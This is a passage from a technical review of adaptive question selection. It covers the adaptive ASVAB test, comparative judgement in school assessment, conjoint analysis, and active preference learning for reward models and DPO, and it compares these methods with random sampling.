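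There is a reasonable case for ignoring most of this. A flexible enough reward model makes only small errors on the comparisons it has seen, so changing their shares has little effect. Farquhar and colleagues' neural networks did no better after correction, and Chatbot Arena's leaderboard kept the same order despite a measurable failure of its model. Random sampling is not neutral either, because it weights comparisons by their frequency in the pool, which depends on whatever prompts someone collected and whatever models wrote the responses. The slope of 0.61 from an even mix is no more correct than the slope of 0.5 from the D-optimal design.

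The argument about flexibility is convincing when raters largely agree and the selection rule covers the whole pool. It is weaker when raters disagree, because even if the model gives every response its own unconstrained score, that score depends on which other responses it is compared with. A flexible model also has little data to support predictions about comparisons unlike those the rule selects.

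Random sampling uses arbitrary weights, but it has the advantage that the designer fixes them before seeing any answers, so they are the same in every repetition of the experiment. The designer can also choose a pool that resembles the comparisons the reward model will later be used on. Under an adaptive rule, the weights depend on the estimate, so with rewards of 0, 3 and 2, two runs of the same experiment can end with slopes of 1 and 3.

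## Studies with human respondents

Military recruiters, examiners and market researchers have used adaptive questioning for decades. Their results test the theory's assumptions that the same formula describes people's answers to easy and hard questions, and that the reported precision is correct.

### A test that adapts to the candidate

The US military uses the Armed Services Vocational Aptitude Battery (ASVAB) to select recruits and assign them to jobs. The Defense Manpower Data Center's *CAT-ASVAB Technical Bulletin #1* (2006) describes how the computerised version chooses its questions. It follows the usual adaptive cycle, starting every candidate at average ability and choosing the unused question with the most Fisher information at the current estimate. To avoid delays, the designers ranked the questions in advance at 37 levels of ability, so the program only looks up the nearest level.

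The question pools were far from the unlimited supply that Chang and Ying's theorem assumes. In 15,500 simulated sessions per pool, the program used only 49 to 99 different questions from each. The pools had too many very easy and very hard questions, some of which the program never asked. In two subjects, they also had too few questions of medium difficulty.

Without further rules, the program would also give every candidate the same first question in a subject, because all candidates start with the same estimate. Candidates could then memorise the most common questions and pass them on, and a right answer would no longer show ability. The designers therefore gave each question an exposure parameter between 0 and 1. When the program selects a question, it draws a random number between 0 and 1 and asks the question only if the number is no higher than the parameter. Otherwise it drops the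 question for the rest of that candidate's test and tries the next most informative one. The designers aimed to show each question to at most one in six candidates in four subjects and one in three in the other five.

Even with this restriction, the adaptive test was shorter and more precise than the paper version in simulations. It had 120 scored questions across nine subjects, compared with about 200 on paper. The table gives figures for five of the subjects, using the first of two adaptive forms.

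| Subject | Questions, paper | Reliability, paper | Questions, adaptive | Reliability, adaptive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General science | 25 | 0.835 | 15 | 0.902 |
| Arithmetic reasoning | 30 | 0.891 | 15 | 0.924 |
| Word knowledge | 35 | 0.902 | 15 | 0.934 |
| Paragraph comprehension | 15 | 0.758 | 10 | 0.847 |
| Shop information | 10 | 0.651 | 10 | 0.874 |

Reliability here is the correlation between two scores for the same person. The researchers simulated 1,900 candidates, who each took every test twice. Shop information is the only subject whose adaptive and conventional tests were the same length, but the adaptive test also used a new, pre-tested question pool, so adaptive selection may not explain the whole gain in reliability. The simulated candidates also followed the model's assumptions exactly, and the Defense Manpower Data Center concedes that real candidates almost certainly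 do not.

Better evidence comes from an experimental version of the adaptive ASVAB, which more than 7,500 people had taken by the mid-1980s. Its scores predicted success in military training at least as well as scores on the paper test did, and this result does not depend on the model being right. According to the official ASVAB website, the adaptive test still has only 10 or 15 scored questions per subject.

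### What the operators changed

The designers rejected maximum likelihood for the final score. It gives no finite estimate for a candidate who gets every question right or every question wrong, and the likelihood can have two peaks in their model, which uses three parameters per question. When they rescored candidates from an earlier study, maximum likelihood estimates also predicted training success less well than estimates that used a prior.

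The prior pulls the score towards the average, most strongly when there are few answers, so a weak candidate could gain by answering one or two questions and then letting the time run out. The designers prevented this by giving an unfinished test the score that random guessing on the remaining questions would produce on average. They ran 240 simulations to find the right penalties. The penalty rarely applies. In a later study of 6,859 candidates, at least 98.5% finished each adaptive subtest.

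They also gave every candidate the same number of questions instead of continuing until the score reached a required precision. The most informative questions suit a limited range of abilities, so a very strong or very weak candidate would face a long test in which each extra question added little. A fixed length also made sessions easier to schedule, and the military didn't have to explain why some candidates got more questions than others.

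### Ranking school work by comparison

Adaptive comparative judgement applies the same idea to work that has no single right answer. Teachers or examiners, known as judges, pick the better of two pieces of work. Software fits a Bradley–Terry model to their choices and next pairs pieces whose estimated scores are close.

Kimbell (2021), in *Examining the reliability of Adaptive Comparative Judgement (ACJ) as an assessment tool*, recounts how his group at Goldsmiths, University of London, developed the method with Alastair Pollitt, an assessment researcher. For the first four rounds, the software paired pieces of work with equal numbers of wins, as in a chess tournament. It then aimed for pairs with a score gap of 0.67, at which the better piece wins about two times in three. An answer about such a pair gives only 90% of the information of one about an evenly matched pair, but the developers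 accepted this to make the choices easier, and the judges found them manageable.

The reported reliabilities were very high. *Using Adaptive Comparative Judgement to Obtain a Highly Reliable Rank Order* (Whitehouse and Pollitt, 2012) describes the second and third studies in this table.

| Work | Pieces | Judges | Comparisons | Reliability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Design portfolios | 357 | 28 | 3,416 | 0.95 |
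| Geography essays | 564 | 23 | 3,519 | 0.97 |
| Children's writing | 1,000 | 54 | 8,161 | 0.96 |

When two examiners marked a similar geography question in the ordinary way, their marks correlated at only 0.59. The judges seemed to agree much more closely after seeing 2.2% of the possible pairs.

The statistic behind these figures is the scale separation reliability,

1 − (mean squared standard error) / (variance of the estimated scores).

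The reliability is meant to give the share of the variation between scores that reflects real differences. For the geography essays, the scores had a standard deviation of 4.96 and a typical standard error of 0.81, so the reliability was 1 − 0.66/24.6 ≈ 0.97. However, a standard deviation that large implies that an essay one standard deviation above another would win 99.3% of the time. Such agreement would be surprising for essays that examiners find hard to mark consistently, and the software estimated it from about 12 comparisons per essay. The scores also correlated at only 0.63 with the official marks, though Whitehouse and Pollitt suspect that a complicated mark scheme had made those marks unreliable.

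### High reliability from random answers

Bramley and Wheadon (2015), in *The reliability of Adaptive Comparative Judgment*, found by simulation that adaptive pairing could produce values of the statistic above 0.8 even from random data. In such data, no piece of work is better than any other, so the true reliability is zero.

A small example shows how this can happen. Suppose the judges toss coins, and an essay wins three of its four comparisons. If its opponents all have a score of 0, its estimated score is ln 3 ≈ 1.10. If they all have a score of 1.10, its estimate is 2.20. Taking the opponents' scores as known, the standard error is 1.15 in both cases. When an essay wins its early comparisons by luck, an adaptive rule pairs it with high-scoring opponents, whose own scores are also high by luck. This spreads out the estimates without changing the standard errors, so the formula counts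 the extra spread as real differences in quality. With enough comparisons the luck would average out, as it must if the estimator is consistent, but a dozen per essay is too few.

The same thing happened with real judges. Vitello and Bramley (2017), in *The effect of adaptivity on the reliability coefficient in comparative judgement*, compared adaptive with non-adaptive pairing for English essays from an exam that pupils in England take at 16. *Is comparative judgement just a quick form of multiple marking* reports that the study used 150 essays of about 500 words each, random pairs in the non-adaptive condition, and separate sets of examiners for the two conditions.

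The reported reliability in the adaptive study was 0.97. To measure how far the scale had stretched, the researchers collected comparisons for every pair in a subset of the essays. The corrected reliability was 0.82, compared with a reported 0.70 for the random design. Vitello and Bramley later revised these two figures to 0.84 and 0.72.

The corrected reliability is still higher than the reliability for random pairs. Adaptive pairing may have collected more information, but differences between the two sets of examiners could also explain the gap. Despite their lower reliability, the scores from random pairs correlated slightly more strongly with the principal examiner's marks, both for the same essay and for a different one.

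A more direct check is to have two panels judge the same work separately. If the reported reliability is accurate, the correlation between the two sets of scores should be about the same. Kimbell reports two such studies in mathematics, with correlations of 0.86 and 0.87 against reported reliabilities of around 0.9. For essays from the International Baccalaureate, a school diploma, the reported reliability was 0.95 but the correlation was only 0.64. Inflated reliability could explain this gap, but so could panels that valued different things in an essay.

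### The developers' reply

The company behind the software investigated and accepted the criticism. Its researchers, Rangel-Smith and Lynch, simulated sessions with 100 pieces of work and up to 40 rounds, with each round adding about one comparison per piece. The inflation was worst in the first ten rounds and when judges were inconsistent. With consistent judges, adaptive pairing reached a given true reliability about ten rounds earlier than random pairing.

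They recommended pairing pieces at least 1.5 to 2.5 points apart, instead of 0.67. They also recommended not trusting the reliability figure before round 15 for the smaller gap or round 12 for the larger one. The wider spacing gives up much of the gain per answer, since a pair 1.5 points apart provides 60% of the information of an even pair, and a pair 2.5 points apart only 28%.

Kimbell, whose project created the method, reports that Bramley accepted a gap of 1.5 with at least 15 rounds. Bramley still asked whether adaptive pairing was worthwhile, since random pairs give a trustworthy result after a few more rounds. Another provider, No More Marking, stopped investigating its own adaptive scheme because of such concerns.

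Later work gives some support to Bramley's doubt. Crompvoets, Béguin and Sijtsma (2020), in *Adaptive Pairwise Comparison for Educational Measurement*, found in simulations that an adaptive rule gave smaller standard errors than random pairing but about equally accurate rank orders. Kinnear, Jones and Davies (2025), in *Comparative judgement as a research tool*, analysed 101 datasets and concluded that ten comparisons per piece are generally enough, which would leave few comparisons for an adaptive rule to save.

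### Fast judgements of long papers

Judges can be consistent and still reward the wrong thing. In *Beyond reliability*, Egelandsdal and Færstad (2026) had nine examiners at a Norwegian university compare 107 law exam papers that already had grades. Each examiner made 90 comparisons in RM Compare, the current successor to the Goldsmiths software. Reliability was 0.89 for climate law and 0.85 for tax law. When the course coordinators converted the rankings into grades, only 49% of the climate law grades and 42% of the tax law grades matched the originals exactly, though more than 90% were within one grade.

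In climate law, where papers were 1,000 to 3,000 words long, two examiners took a median of only 18 to 24 seconds per comparison. Each examiner saw a paper about three times on average, so later comparisons needed less reading, but some examiners admitted reading only parts of the papers. Several described the task as mechanical or mentally tiring. In tax law, where the papers were longer and examiners had to give a written reason for each choice, median times ranged from 2 to 22 minutes.

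The comparisons seem to have favoured papers that were easy to read. An experienced examiner reviewed the papers whose grade had changed by one step. Of the 25 that did worse under comparison, the reviewer rated 17 as hard to read and none as fluent. Of the 26 that did better, 13 were rated fluent and 4 hard to read. If all the examiners rely on readability, their choices agree and reliability is high, but the estimates converge to a measure of readability more than of legal reasoning. Egelandsdal and Færstad compared the method with ordinary grading and not with random pairs, so this preference may come from comparing long papers quickly, however the pairs are chosen.

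The total workload can be large even when each comparison is quick. In a 2014 study, five science teachers needed 14 hours to judge 154 short answers by comparison, but only three hours to mark them.

### Balanced questions in market research

Conjoint analysis is a market-research method that estimates how much buyers value each feature of a product from their reactions to whole products. In *Fast Polyhedral Adaptive Conjoint Estimation* (2003), Toubia, Simester and colleagues developed an adaptive version. Each answer rules out some of the possible feature weights, and the method chooses the next question to shrink the remaining set as quickly as possible.

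Simulations compared this rule with random questions, efficient fixed designs and an older adaptive method. The new rule was best or tied for best when there were few questions, but fixed designs sometimes did better when there were many. A field test with 330 respondents gave consistent results. It checked the predictions against answers to further questions and each respondent's real choice of a laptop bag worth about $100.

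The older method relied on utility balance, asking about two products that the respondent was predicted to like equally. Hauser and Toubia (2005), in *The Impact of Utility Balance and Endogeneity in Conjoint Analysis*, found that this biases the estimates, making small weights too large relative to big ones. They call the cause a winner's curse. The software looks for the most evenly balanced pair, but a pair often seems balanced partly because of errors in the current estimates, so the choice of question is related to those errors. In their data, the bias was about as large as the ordinary noise in the answers.

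Balance also limits what can be learned from the answers. For the rater with weights of 0.8 on correct facts and −0.2 on sentences, two summaries are balanced if one has an extra fact and four extra sentences, or twice as many of both. Every balanced question therefore has a feature difference in the direction (1, 4). The answers show that one fact offsets four extra sentences, but not whether the rater cares a lot about both or hardly at all. Real pairs are only approximately balanced, so they provide a little information about the overall size of the weights.

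Liu, Otter and Allenby replied in *Investigating Endogeneity Bias in Marketing* (2007) that an analyst who uses the likelihood of all the data can ignore how the questions were chosen, because the question-selection rule cancels out. Both this and Hauser and Toubia's result can hold, because an adaptive rule can bias the average estimate without changing the likelihood.

The condition that the analyst uses all the data matters when respondents differ. Suppose half of the respondents choose bag A 80% of the time against any other bag, and the other half choose it 20% of the time. Everyone first compares A with B, and only those who choose A go on to compare it with C. Of these, 80% are from the first group, so A beats C 68% of the time, compared with 50% if all respondents made the comparison. An analyst who discards the first answers will therefore overestimate A's popularity. Keeping those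 answers and fitting a model that allows for two kinds of respondent can correct for the selection.

### Easier questions for robots

Robotics researchers use comparisons to learn how people want a machine to behave. *Active Preference-Based Learning of Reward Functions* (Sadigh, Dragan and colleagues, 2017) describes software that generates pairs of driving manoeuvres for people to compare. Like the polyhedral method, the software chose questions to eliminate as much of the remaining range of weights as possible. In a simulated driving task, it learned faster than methods that chose questions without using earlier answers or that could only select from ready-made pairs. The researchers also ran a user study.

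In *Asking Easy Questions*, Bıyık, Palan and colleagues (2019) found a flaw in this kind of criterion. Under the Bradley–Terry model, a question that shows the same manoeuvre twice gets the highest score, even though the answer reveals nothing about θ. Every possible θ gives each answer a probability of one half, so the criterion counts half of the remaining possibilities as removed whichever answer comes back, and no question can guarantee more than half.

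They proposed expected information gain instead, which gives that question a score of zero and favours questions that the rater can answer easily but the software cannot yet predict. Their method can also set a penalty for each question and stop when no question's expected information gain exceeds its penalty. In simulations and a user study, it asked easier questions and learned the reward faster. So a designer can sometimes choose questions that are both easy for the rater and useful for the estimate. However, the basic score measures difficulty only by how close the predicted probability of an answer is to one half, so it does not account for a rater who gets tired or slows down.

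### What a hard comparison costs

The Bradley–Terry model allows for more upsets in close contests, but not for raters who read less carefully or guess when a choice is hard. The law examiners disliked choosing between papers with different but comparable strengths. Hauser and Toubia found in one dataset that balanced questions produced response errors at least as large as those from a non-adaptive design. In the geography study, judges who took longer tended to disagree more with the others (the correlation between median time and inconsistency was 0.60). Because this correlation compares judges rather than pairs, it is only indirect evidence that hard pairs take longer to judge and produce noisier responses.

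If raters do take longer on hard pairs, the best pair to ask about can change. A pair 1.5 points apart gives 60% as much information as an even pair, so it gives more information per minute if raters answer it in less than 60% of the time. Guessing can also make the easier pair more informative. If raters answer even pairs at random 30% of the time, the information from an even pair falls from 0.25 to about 0.12, while a pair 1.5 points apart that raters judge attentively gives 0.15.

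Guessing more often on harder comparisons also makes the estimate depend on which pairs raters compare. Suppose four essays have true scores of 0, 0.5, 1 and 1.5. Raters judge the best against the worst attentively but guess 30% of the time when they compare neighbours. Comparing the best and worst directly gives the correct gap of 1.5. If raters compare only neighbours, the better essay wins 58.6% of the time instead of 62.2%, so each gap is estimated at 0.35 instead of 0.5. The estimated gap between the best and worst is then 1.04, and more comparisons of neighbours will not correct the error.

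## Experiments on reward models with simulated raters

Comparing selection rules with human raters is expensive, because each rule selects different comparisons and so needs its own answers. Testing eight rules five times each, with 10,000 answers per run, would take 400,000 answers, or $520,000 at $1.30 each. Most experiments on reward models therefore use a simulated rater, usually a stronger reward model or a large language model that picks the better of two responses.

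### The information matrix of the last layer

Shen and colleagues apply the adaptive cycle to a neural network by treating the inputs to its last layer as the features φ and that layer's weights as θ, so the D-optimal gain has its usual formula. They compute the information matrix from the current network's features and predicted odds. After each batch of answers, they retrain the whole network on all the answers so far.

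A language model, which stays unchanged, first converts each prompt and response into an embedding, a long list of numbers that represents the text. A small network with three hidden layers of 64 units then scores the embedding. The information matrix therefore has only 64 rows and columns, compared with 4,096 for the last layer of LLaMA 7B, and retraining on 10,000 answers takes a few minutes.

Their fast batch selection method ranks the candidates by w xᵀΛ⁻¹x, where Λ is now the information the designer would have after asking about every candidate once. These values add up to the number of weights, so with 64 weights and 20,000 candidates they average 0.0032. The method selects the pairs furthest above this average, which have both an uncertain winner and a feature difference that is unusual in the pool.

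### Assumptions that no longer hold

The consistency theorems require φ to be fixed, but retraining changes it. The last-layer matrix also treats the lower layers as known, so it can indicate high precision even when those layers fail to capture something raters care about. Liu and colleagues, whose dual method also chooses the rater, came closer to the theorems' assumptions by keeping the language model's features fixed and training only a linear reward.

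The weights of the full network are not identified either. Many networks use units that output zero for a negative input and pass a positive input on unchanged. Doubling the weights and bias feeding into such a unit and halving the weight on its output leaves every score the same. The estimate therefore has no single θ* to converge to, because infinitely many parameter values make identical predictions. The scores could still converge, but the theorems do not prove this for a network. Like a change of measurement scale, this rescaling can alter which comparisons the A- and E-criteria choose, but it can alter the D-criterion's choices only if the matrix includes a fixed prior.

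Developers also usually stop training before the likelihood reaches its maximum. A flexible network can often reproduce every answer it has seen. This is a case of separation, so no finite scores maximise the likelihood, and the predicted odds depend partly on the length of training. If a longer run doubles all the scores, a gap of 1 becomes 2 and w falls from 0.197 to 0.105, while a gap of 3 becomes 6 and w falls from 0.045 to 0.0025. The first pair's w rises from about four times the second's to about 43 times. The rule therefore shifts towards close contests without any new answers from raters.

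Shen and colleagues suggest that the last-layer method works anyway because a language model's embeddings are already close to linear features. They note that the method depends on the embeddings carrying the relevant information. *ActiveDPO* (Lin, 2026) instead derives a selection criterion for non-linear rewards and reports better results than existing methods on several models and datasets.

### Eight selection methods on chatbot data

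Shen and colleagues compared eight methods, including the D-optimal rule with and without information from earlier batches, entropy sampling, and BatchBALD, a batch version of BALD. Another rule maximised the determinant of Σ xxᵀ, ignoring the predicted odds. A coreset method selected a small set of comparisons intended to give nearly the same model as the full pool, and a maximum-difference rule chose the pairs with the largest predicted score gaps.

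The prompts came from Anthropic's Helpful and Harmless datasets, and the embeddings came from three language models, Gemma 2B, Gemma 7B and LLaMA 3 8B. The training set had 40,000 prompts with ten responses each. A stronger, publicly available reward model, which the researchers call the golden reward model, simulated the rater. In each round they drew 500 prompts at random, and each method selected a batch of 125, 250, 500 or 1,000 comparisons from 20,000 candidates. Every experiment ran with five random seeds.

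The tests used 2,000 further prompts with 500 responses each. They measured how closely the trained model's ranking of the 500 responses matched the golden model's, and what score the golden model gave the response that the trained model ranked first.

The two D-optimal methods did best on both measures, across both datasets and all three language models, and their results varied less between runs. Shen and colleagues present the results as learning curves and do not calculate how many answers the methods saved. Smaller batches improved the D-optimal methods, as expected if φ and θ̂ become outdated within a large batch, but had no clear effect on the others. Drawing 1,000 prompts per round instead of 500, or using 128 hidden units instead of 64, made little difference.

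A two-dimensional example suggests how the rules differ. The true reward had two peaks, and each rule chose 200 comparisons per round among 1,000 random points. The D-optimal rule often compared many points with the same one, much as a designer compares new options with a fixed reference. Entropy sampling mostly paired points with similar rewards, and the maximum-difference rule paired extreme points with many others.

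The advantage may be smaller with human answers, since the D-optimal rule's performance levelled off when Zhao and Jun used the human choices in Anthropic's data. But they trained only a linear layer, which may also have contributed.

### Comparisons across prompts

Shen and colleagues tried comparing responses to different prompts as well as the usual pairs of responses to the same prompt. In a cross-prompt comparison, the rater judges which of the two responses better suits its own prompt. With 500 prompts and ten responses each, there are 22,500 pairs within prompts and about 12.5 million across them.

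Comparing responses across prompts made learning more efficient in most cases, and entropy sampling gained the most. This is probably because two responses to the same prompt are often similar, so a pair with even odds may also have a small x, and entropy sampling will select it anyway. Responses to different prompts can have equal rewards and still differ in many features, so comparing them provides more information.

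The golden model can easily compare responses to different prompts because it scores every prompt and response on a single scale. People may find it much harder to decide whether a good recipe is better than a good explanation of a tax rule. Treating the golden model's answers as the truth is also a problem if it learned only from pairs within prompts, because its choices across prompts then partly reflect the arbitrary constant in each prompt's scores. Shen and colleagues acknowledge that the reward may vary sharply from one prompt to another, which would make comparisons across prompts less useful.

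### What a simulated rater leaves out

Given scores for two responses, a simulated rater can either pick A with the Bradley–Terry probability σ(s_A − s_B) or always pick the higher-scoring response. Shen and colleagues used Bradley–Terry probabilities in the two-dimensional illustration, but for the language models they say only that the golden model was the annotator.

The first method guarantees that the rater follows the Bradley–Terry model. With the second, the rater answers even the closest pair without error, so a few close pairs can locate the boundary between winning and losing very precisely, as in a binary search. This favours rules that choose close pairs, even though people answer those least reliably.

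In both cases, all the answers come from one set of scores. The simulated rater does not tire, favor a response because it comes first, or belong to a group with different tastes, and its underlying preferences cannot form a cycle. These tests therefore measure efficiency, the number of answers a rule needs to recover the scores of a rater who fits the model, but not robustness to raters who do not fit it.

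Suppose a simulated rater gives explanations with 0, 1 and 2 worked examples rewards of 0, 1 and 2, so that a straight line fits exactly. Asking only about the pair 0–2, as the D-optimal rule does, takes 27% fewer answers than an even mix of 0–1 and 0–2, and the estimated slope converges to the right value. But if the real rewards are 0, 1 and 1, the same rule leads to a slope of 0.5 and a prediction that the second example helps as much as the first, an error the simulation would not reveal.

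Simulated raters make it practical to test a whole ranking of responses. Comparing every pair among 500 responses to a single prompt would take 124,750 human comparisons, while a golden model can rank them all with only 500 scores. However, any mistake the golden model makes counts as correct in both training and testing.

### Designs fixed in advance

Mukherjee and colleagues compute the whole design before asking any questions. In each question, the rater ranks K responses. They model the ranking with the Plackett–Luce model, in which the rater first picks a favourite, choosing each response with probability proportional to the exponential of its score, then repeats this with the remaining responses until all are ranked. When K = 2, this is the Bradley–Terry model.

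They represent list i by a matrix Aᵢ whose columns are the feature differences of all the pairs in the list. If list i gets a share πᵢ of the questions, the design matrix is

V = Σᵢ πᵢ AᵢAᵢᵀ.

They prove a matrix version of the Kiefer–Wolfowitz theorem, in which tr(AᵢᵀV⁻¹Aᵢ) replaces xᵀM⁻¹x. With k weights, at least one optimal design uses no more than k(k + 1)/2 lists. V does not include the predicted odds, so the design cannot favour close contests. Leaving them out means that the design needs no starting estimate, many raters can work at once, and the ordinary theory for fixed questions applies.

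For numerical ratings of each response, Mukherjee and colleagues show that with the D-optimal design, the largest squared prediction error over the lists is at most of order k²/n, ignoring logarithms. They obtain similar results for rankings. Uniform sampling can do much worse. In their example, only one of L lists contains a certain feature, and the bound for uniform sampling is of order kL/n. With 1,000 lists and 1,000 questions, that list gets one question on average under uniform sampling and 500 under the D-optimal design. On existing question-answering problems, their method put fewer pairs in the wrong order than the alternatives.

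Schacht, Sheebaelhamd and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Personalization of Generative Models via Optimal Experimental Design*, used a fixed design to learn which images a person likes. Their method, ED-PBRL, builds four prompts at a time from a vocabulary that includes subjects, styles and lighting, and an image generator draws each one. The prompts grow over six steps, and at each step the rater picks the best of the four images. The true choice probabilities are unknown, so the design assumes that each image has a one in four chance of being picked. It optimises the shares of individual words instead of whole prompts, which avoids searching a huge number of combinations. For about 5,000 vocabulary items, the calculation takes around ten minutes on one graphics processor.

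The main test used GPT-4.1-mini, a language model from OpenAI, as the rater. It received a description of a style and chose the images that matched it best. After 50 episodes, or 300 choices, the reward from ED-PBRL predicted 60.4% of held-out choices, compared with 51.1% for random prompts and 25% for guessing. The difference varied widely between the ten styles:

| Style | ED-PBRL | Random | Difference (points) |
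|---|---|---|---|
| Cyberpunk | 81.1% | 52.8% | +28.3 |
| Ancient | 71.7% | 48.9% | +22.8 |
| Watercolour | 61.7% | 39.4% | +22.2 |
| Futuristic | 77.2% | 57.2% | +20.0 |
| Medieval | 66.7% | 50.6% | +16.1 |
| Sunny | 48.9% | 35.0% | +13.9 |
| Minimalist | 53.9% | 45.6% | +8.3 |
| Noir | 47.2% | 51.7% | −4.4 |
| Landscape | 51.1% | 61.7% | −10.6 |
| Forest | 45.0% | 67.8% | −22.8 |

If we treat the ten styles as a random sample, the average gain of 9.4 points has a standard error of about 5.3. The 95% interval then runs from about −3 to 21 points, so the gain could be large but could also be due to the choice of styles.

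Schacht and colleagues also bound the mean squared error of a penalised estimate by a constant times Λ⁻¹. They assume, among other things, that the squared length of θ* is at most 1/λ, where λ sets the strength of the penalty. But in their experiments with a known θ*, θ* has length one and λ is 100, so the bound does not cover them. With this λ and features of length one, the assumption would mean that the favourite in a two-way comparison wins at most 55% of the time.

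### Direct preference optimisation

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains a language model on comparisons without first fitting a separate reward model. It defines the reward of a response as

β ln(π / π₀),

where π is the probability that the model being trained gives to the response, π₀ is the probability that the original model gave to it, and β is a constant. Training then maximises the Bradley–Terry likelihood of the raters' choices under these implicit rewards.

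Muldrew, Hayes and colleagues (2024), in *Active Preference Learning for Large Language Models*, selected the pairs with the largest predicted reward gaps, the opposite of uncertainty sampling. They hoped to find pairs about which the model was confidently wrong, because these change the weights most in DPO. This requires an overconfident model, since a well-calibrated one would be wrong about only one in 20 pairs it predicts with 95% confidence. They did find many confident mistakes among the selected pairs. They also tested a combined rule that first selects prompts for which the model's responses are most uncertain.

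The experiments used two models with about 800 million parameters each, one to complete film reviews and the other to summarise Reddit posts. GPT-4 was both the rater and the judge of the final results. It gave the same answer to a repeated question more than 90% of the time, compared with about 60% for GPT-3.5. The table shows average win rates over nine runs, measured against the original model for reviews and against human-written summaries for Reddit posts.

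| Task | Answers | Random | Largest gap | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reviews | 128 | 67% | 68% | 68% |
| Reviews | 256 | 76% | 82% | 81% |
| Reviews | 512 | 84% | 87% | 89% |
| Reviews | 768 | 88% | 90% | 92% |
| Summaries | 128 | 51% | 52% | 53% |
| Summaries | 256 | 55% | 56% | 55% |
| Summaries | 384 | 55% | 58% | 59% |
| Summaries | 512 | 56% | 60% | 59% |

Active selection made no clear difference in the first batch, when the model had no information about the rater's preferences. On reviews, the combined rule then reached 89% with 512 answers, while random selection reached 88% with 768, a saving of about a third. On summaries, the largest-gap rule did slightly better with 384 answers than random selection did with 512, but the standard errors are about one point. According to slides from Stanford's course, well-chosen comparisons can save 80% of the annotation cost. On reviews,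 that would mean matching random selection's 768-answer result with about 154 answers.

Kveton, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Active Learning for Direct Preference Optimization*, apply the D-optimal rule to DPO. They assume that the log-probability of a response is linear in last-layer features, apart from a constant for each prompt. If the original model has the same form with weights θ₀, the probability p of choosing the first response is σ(βxᵀ(θ − θ₀)) and the information is β²p(1 − p)xxᵀ. The usual greedy rule then applies, and they call this method ADPO. A second version, ADPO+, fits θ to all the answers before selecting any pairs. It is meant to choose a smaller training set from existing answers, so it saves computing time but not raters' time.

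For both versions, they prove that with probability at least 1 − δ the largest error in xᵀθ̂ over the pool is at most of order

k √(ln(1/δ) / n),

ignoring other logarithms. Zhao and Jun describe this as a worst-case guarantee. It assumes fixed features, with feature differences and weights of length at most one. It also assumes that the pool is diverse enough for the best unanswered pair always to be nearly as informative as the best pair overall. Each pair can be asked only once, so this condition can fail when the informative pairs run out, and Kveton and colleagues do not derive a limit on the constant involved.

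The bound is too loose to be useful in the paper's experiments with language models, where k is 4,096 and n is at most about 4,096. The bound is then of order 64, but the assumptions already limit the error to 2.

The first tests used pairs made from two image datasets, with answers drawn from a logistic model, so they match most of the theory's assumptions. There were 384 features and 65,536 pairs. On the first dataset, ADPO+ needed fewer than 8,192 answers to match the maximum error of uniform sampling after 32,768. It needed fewer than half as many answers as an unweighted D-optimal rule, which ignores the predicted odds. However, ADPO+ used every answer in the pool to guide its choices. ADPO, which did not have access to the answers in advance, had the second-lowest maximum error. With many answers, ADPO did better than uniform sampling, the unweighted D-optimal rule and Muldrew and colleagues'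 rule on all the measures.

The results with language models were less clear. Kveton and colleagues used 5,000 pairs from Nectar, a preference dataset, to train Llama 3.2 3B and Phi-3. ADPO was among the best three of the five methods for larger samples, but there was no clear trend in accuracy. Kveton and colleagues suggest that many of the responses were too similar in quality to separate. The small pool may be another reason, because any two rules that each select 4,096 of the 5,000 pairs must share at least 3,192, or 78% of each selection. Accuracy was also averaged over the whole pool, including the training pairs.

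### When random selection keeps up

An early test on human answers found no benefit from active selection. Gleave and Irving (2022), in *Uncertainty Estimation for Language Reward Models*, used 92,858 human comparisons of summaries of Reddit posts. They trained an ensemble of reward models from the same 417-million-parameter language model, giving each a different last layer and weighting its training data differently. They then tested three selection rules, each of which repeatedly chose one of 16 randomly drawn comparisons, up to a total of 4,096 answers. One rule chose the comparison on which the ensemble disagreed most, another chose the one closest to even odds, and the third followed a randomly chosen member of the ensemble. Over five runs, none did significantly better than random selection.

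Gleave and Irving trained a model on all the human answers and used it as a simulated rater whose choice probabilities were known. Disagreement among the ensemble's members was only weakly related to the ensemble's actual error. The rank correlation was about 0.25 with three members and at most 0.36 with 42, and a correlation of 0.36 explains only about 13% of the variation. They suspected that the members were too similar because they all started from the same language model.

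The test also had little room to show an improvement. Even after training on the full dataset, a model of this size agreed with the human raters only 62% of the time, 12 points better than guessing. A rule that greatly reduced the number of answers needed could still have changed accuracy by only a point or two, which would be hard to detect in five runs. None of the rules used an information matrix, so the result does not rule out a benefit from D-optimal selection. *Deep Bayesian Active Learning for Preference Modeling in Large Language Models* (2024) later proposed selecting for both model uncertainty and prompts unlike those already chosen, to rely less on such uncertainty estimates.

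The more recent *Random Is Hard to Beat* (Oh, Lee and colleagues, 2026) compared random and active selection for DPO, using models with 1.7 to 7 billion parameters and training data for harmlessness, helpfulness and general instructions. The active rule resembled the combined rule of Muldrew and colleagues, selecting prompts with uncertain responses and then pairs with large reward gaps. The model being trained generated new responses throughout. The table gives average win rates against the starting model over three runs, with models from OpenAI's GPT-5 family as both rater and judge.

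| Data | Model trained | Rater | Random | Active |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmlessness | Llama 3.2 3B | GPT-5-mini | 85.5% | 78.5% |
| Harmlessness | Qwen3 1.7B | GPT-5-mini | 85.1% | 66.4% |
| Harmlessness | Gemma 2B | GPT-5-mini | 68.5% | 65.1% |
| Instructions | Qwen2.5 7B | GPT-5 | 54.7% | 49.0% |
| Instructions | Qwen2.5 7B | GPT-5-mini | 58.1% | 51.6% |
| Instructions | Qwen2.5 7B | GPT-5-nano | 53.4% | 49.1% |

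Random selection had the higher average in all six cases. Oh and colleagues suggest that a well-trained model's own responses are already varied and relevant enough for random pairs to work well.

With reward models as raters, the results for the same two kinds of data were more mixed. Active selection had the higher average in nine of 15 cases, but some differences were small and some results varied widely between runs. For Gemma 2B with a safety-focused reward model as rater, for example, active selection averaged 76% and random selection 55%, each with a standard deviation of about 20 points. In several cases random selection scored lower partly because some of its runs collapsed. Oh and colleagues think active selection may help prevent such failures in fragile models.

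The active rule that Oh and colleagues tested also took 181 seconds per cycle of selection and training, compared with nine seconds for random selection. The extra time matters less when people supply the answers at more than a dollar each. The D-optimal rule may perform differently, because Oh and colleagues tested only a rule that favours large predicted gaps. In experiments by Shen and colleagues, that kind of rule did worse than D-optimal selection.

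## Effects on the language model trained with the reward

Developers rarely want a reward model for its own sake. They use it to train a language model, usually to maximise

J(π) = average reward − β · KL(π, π₀),

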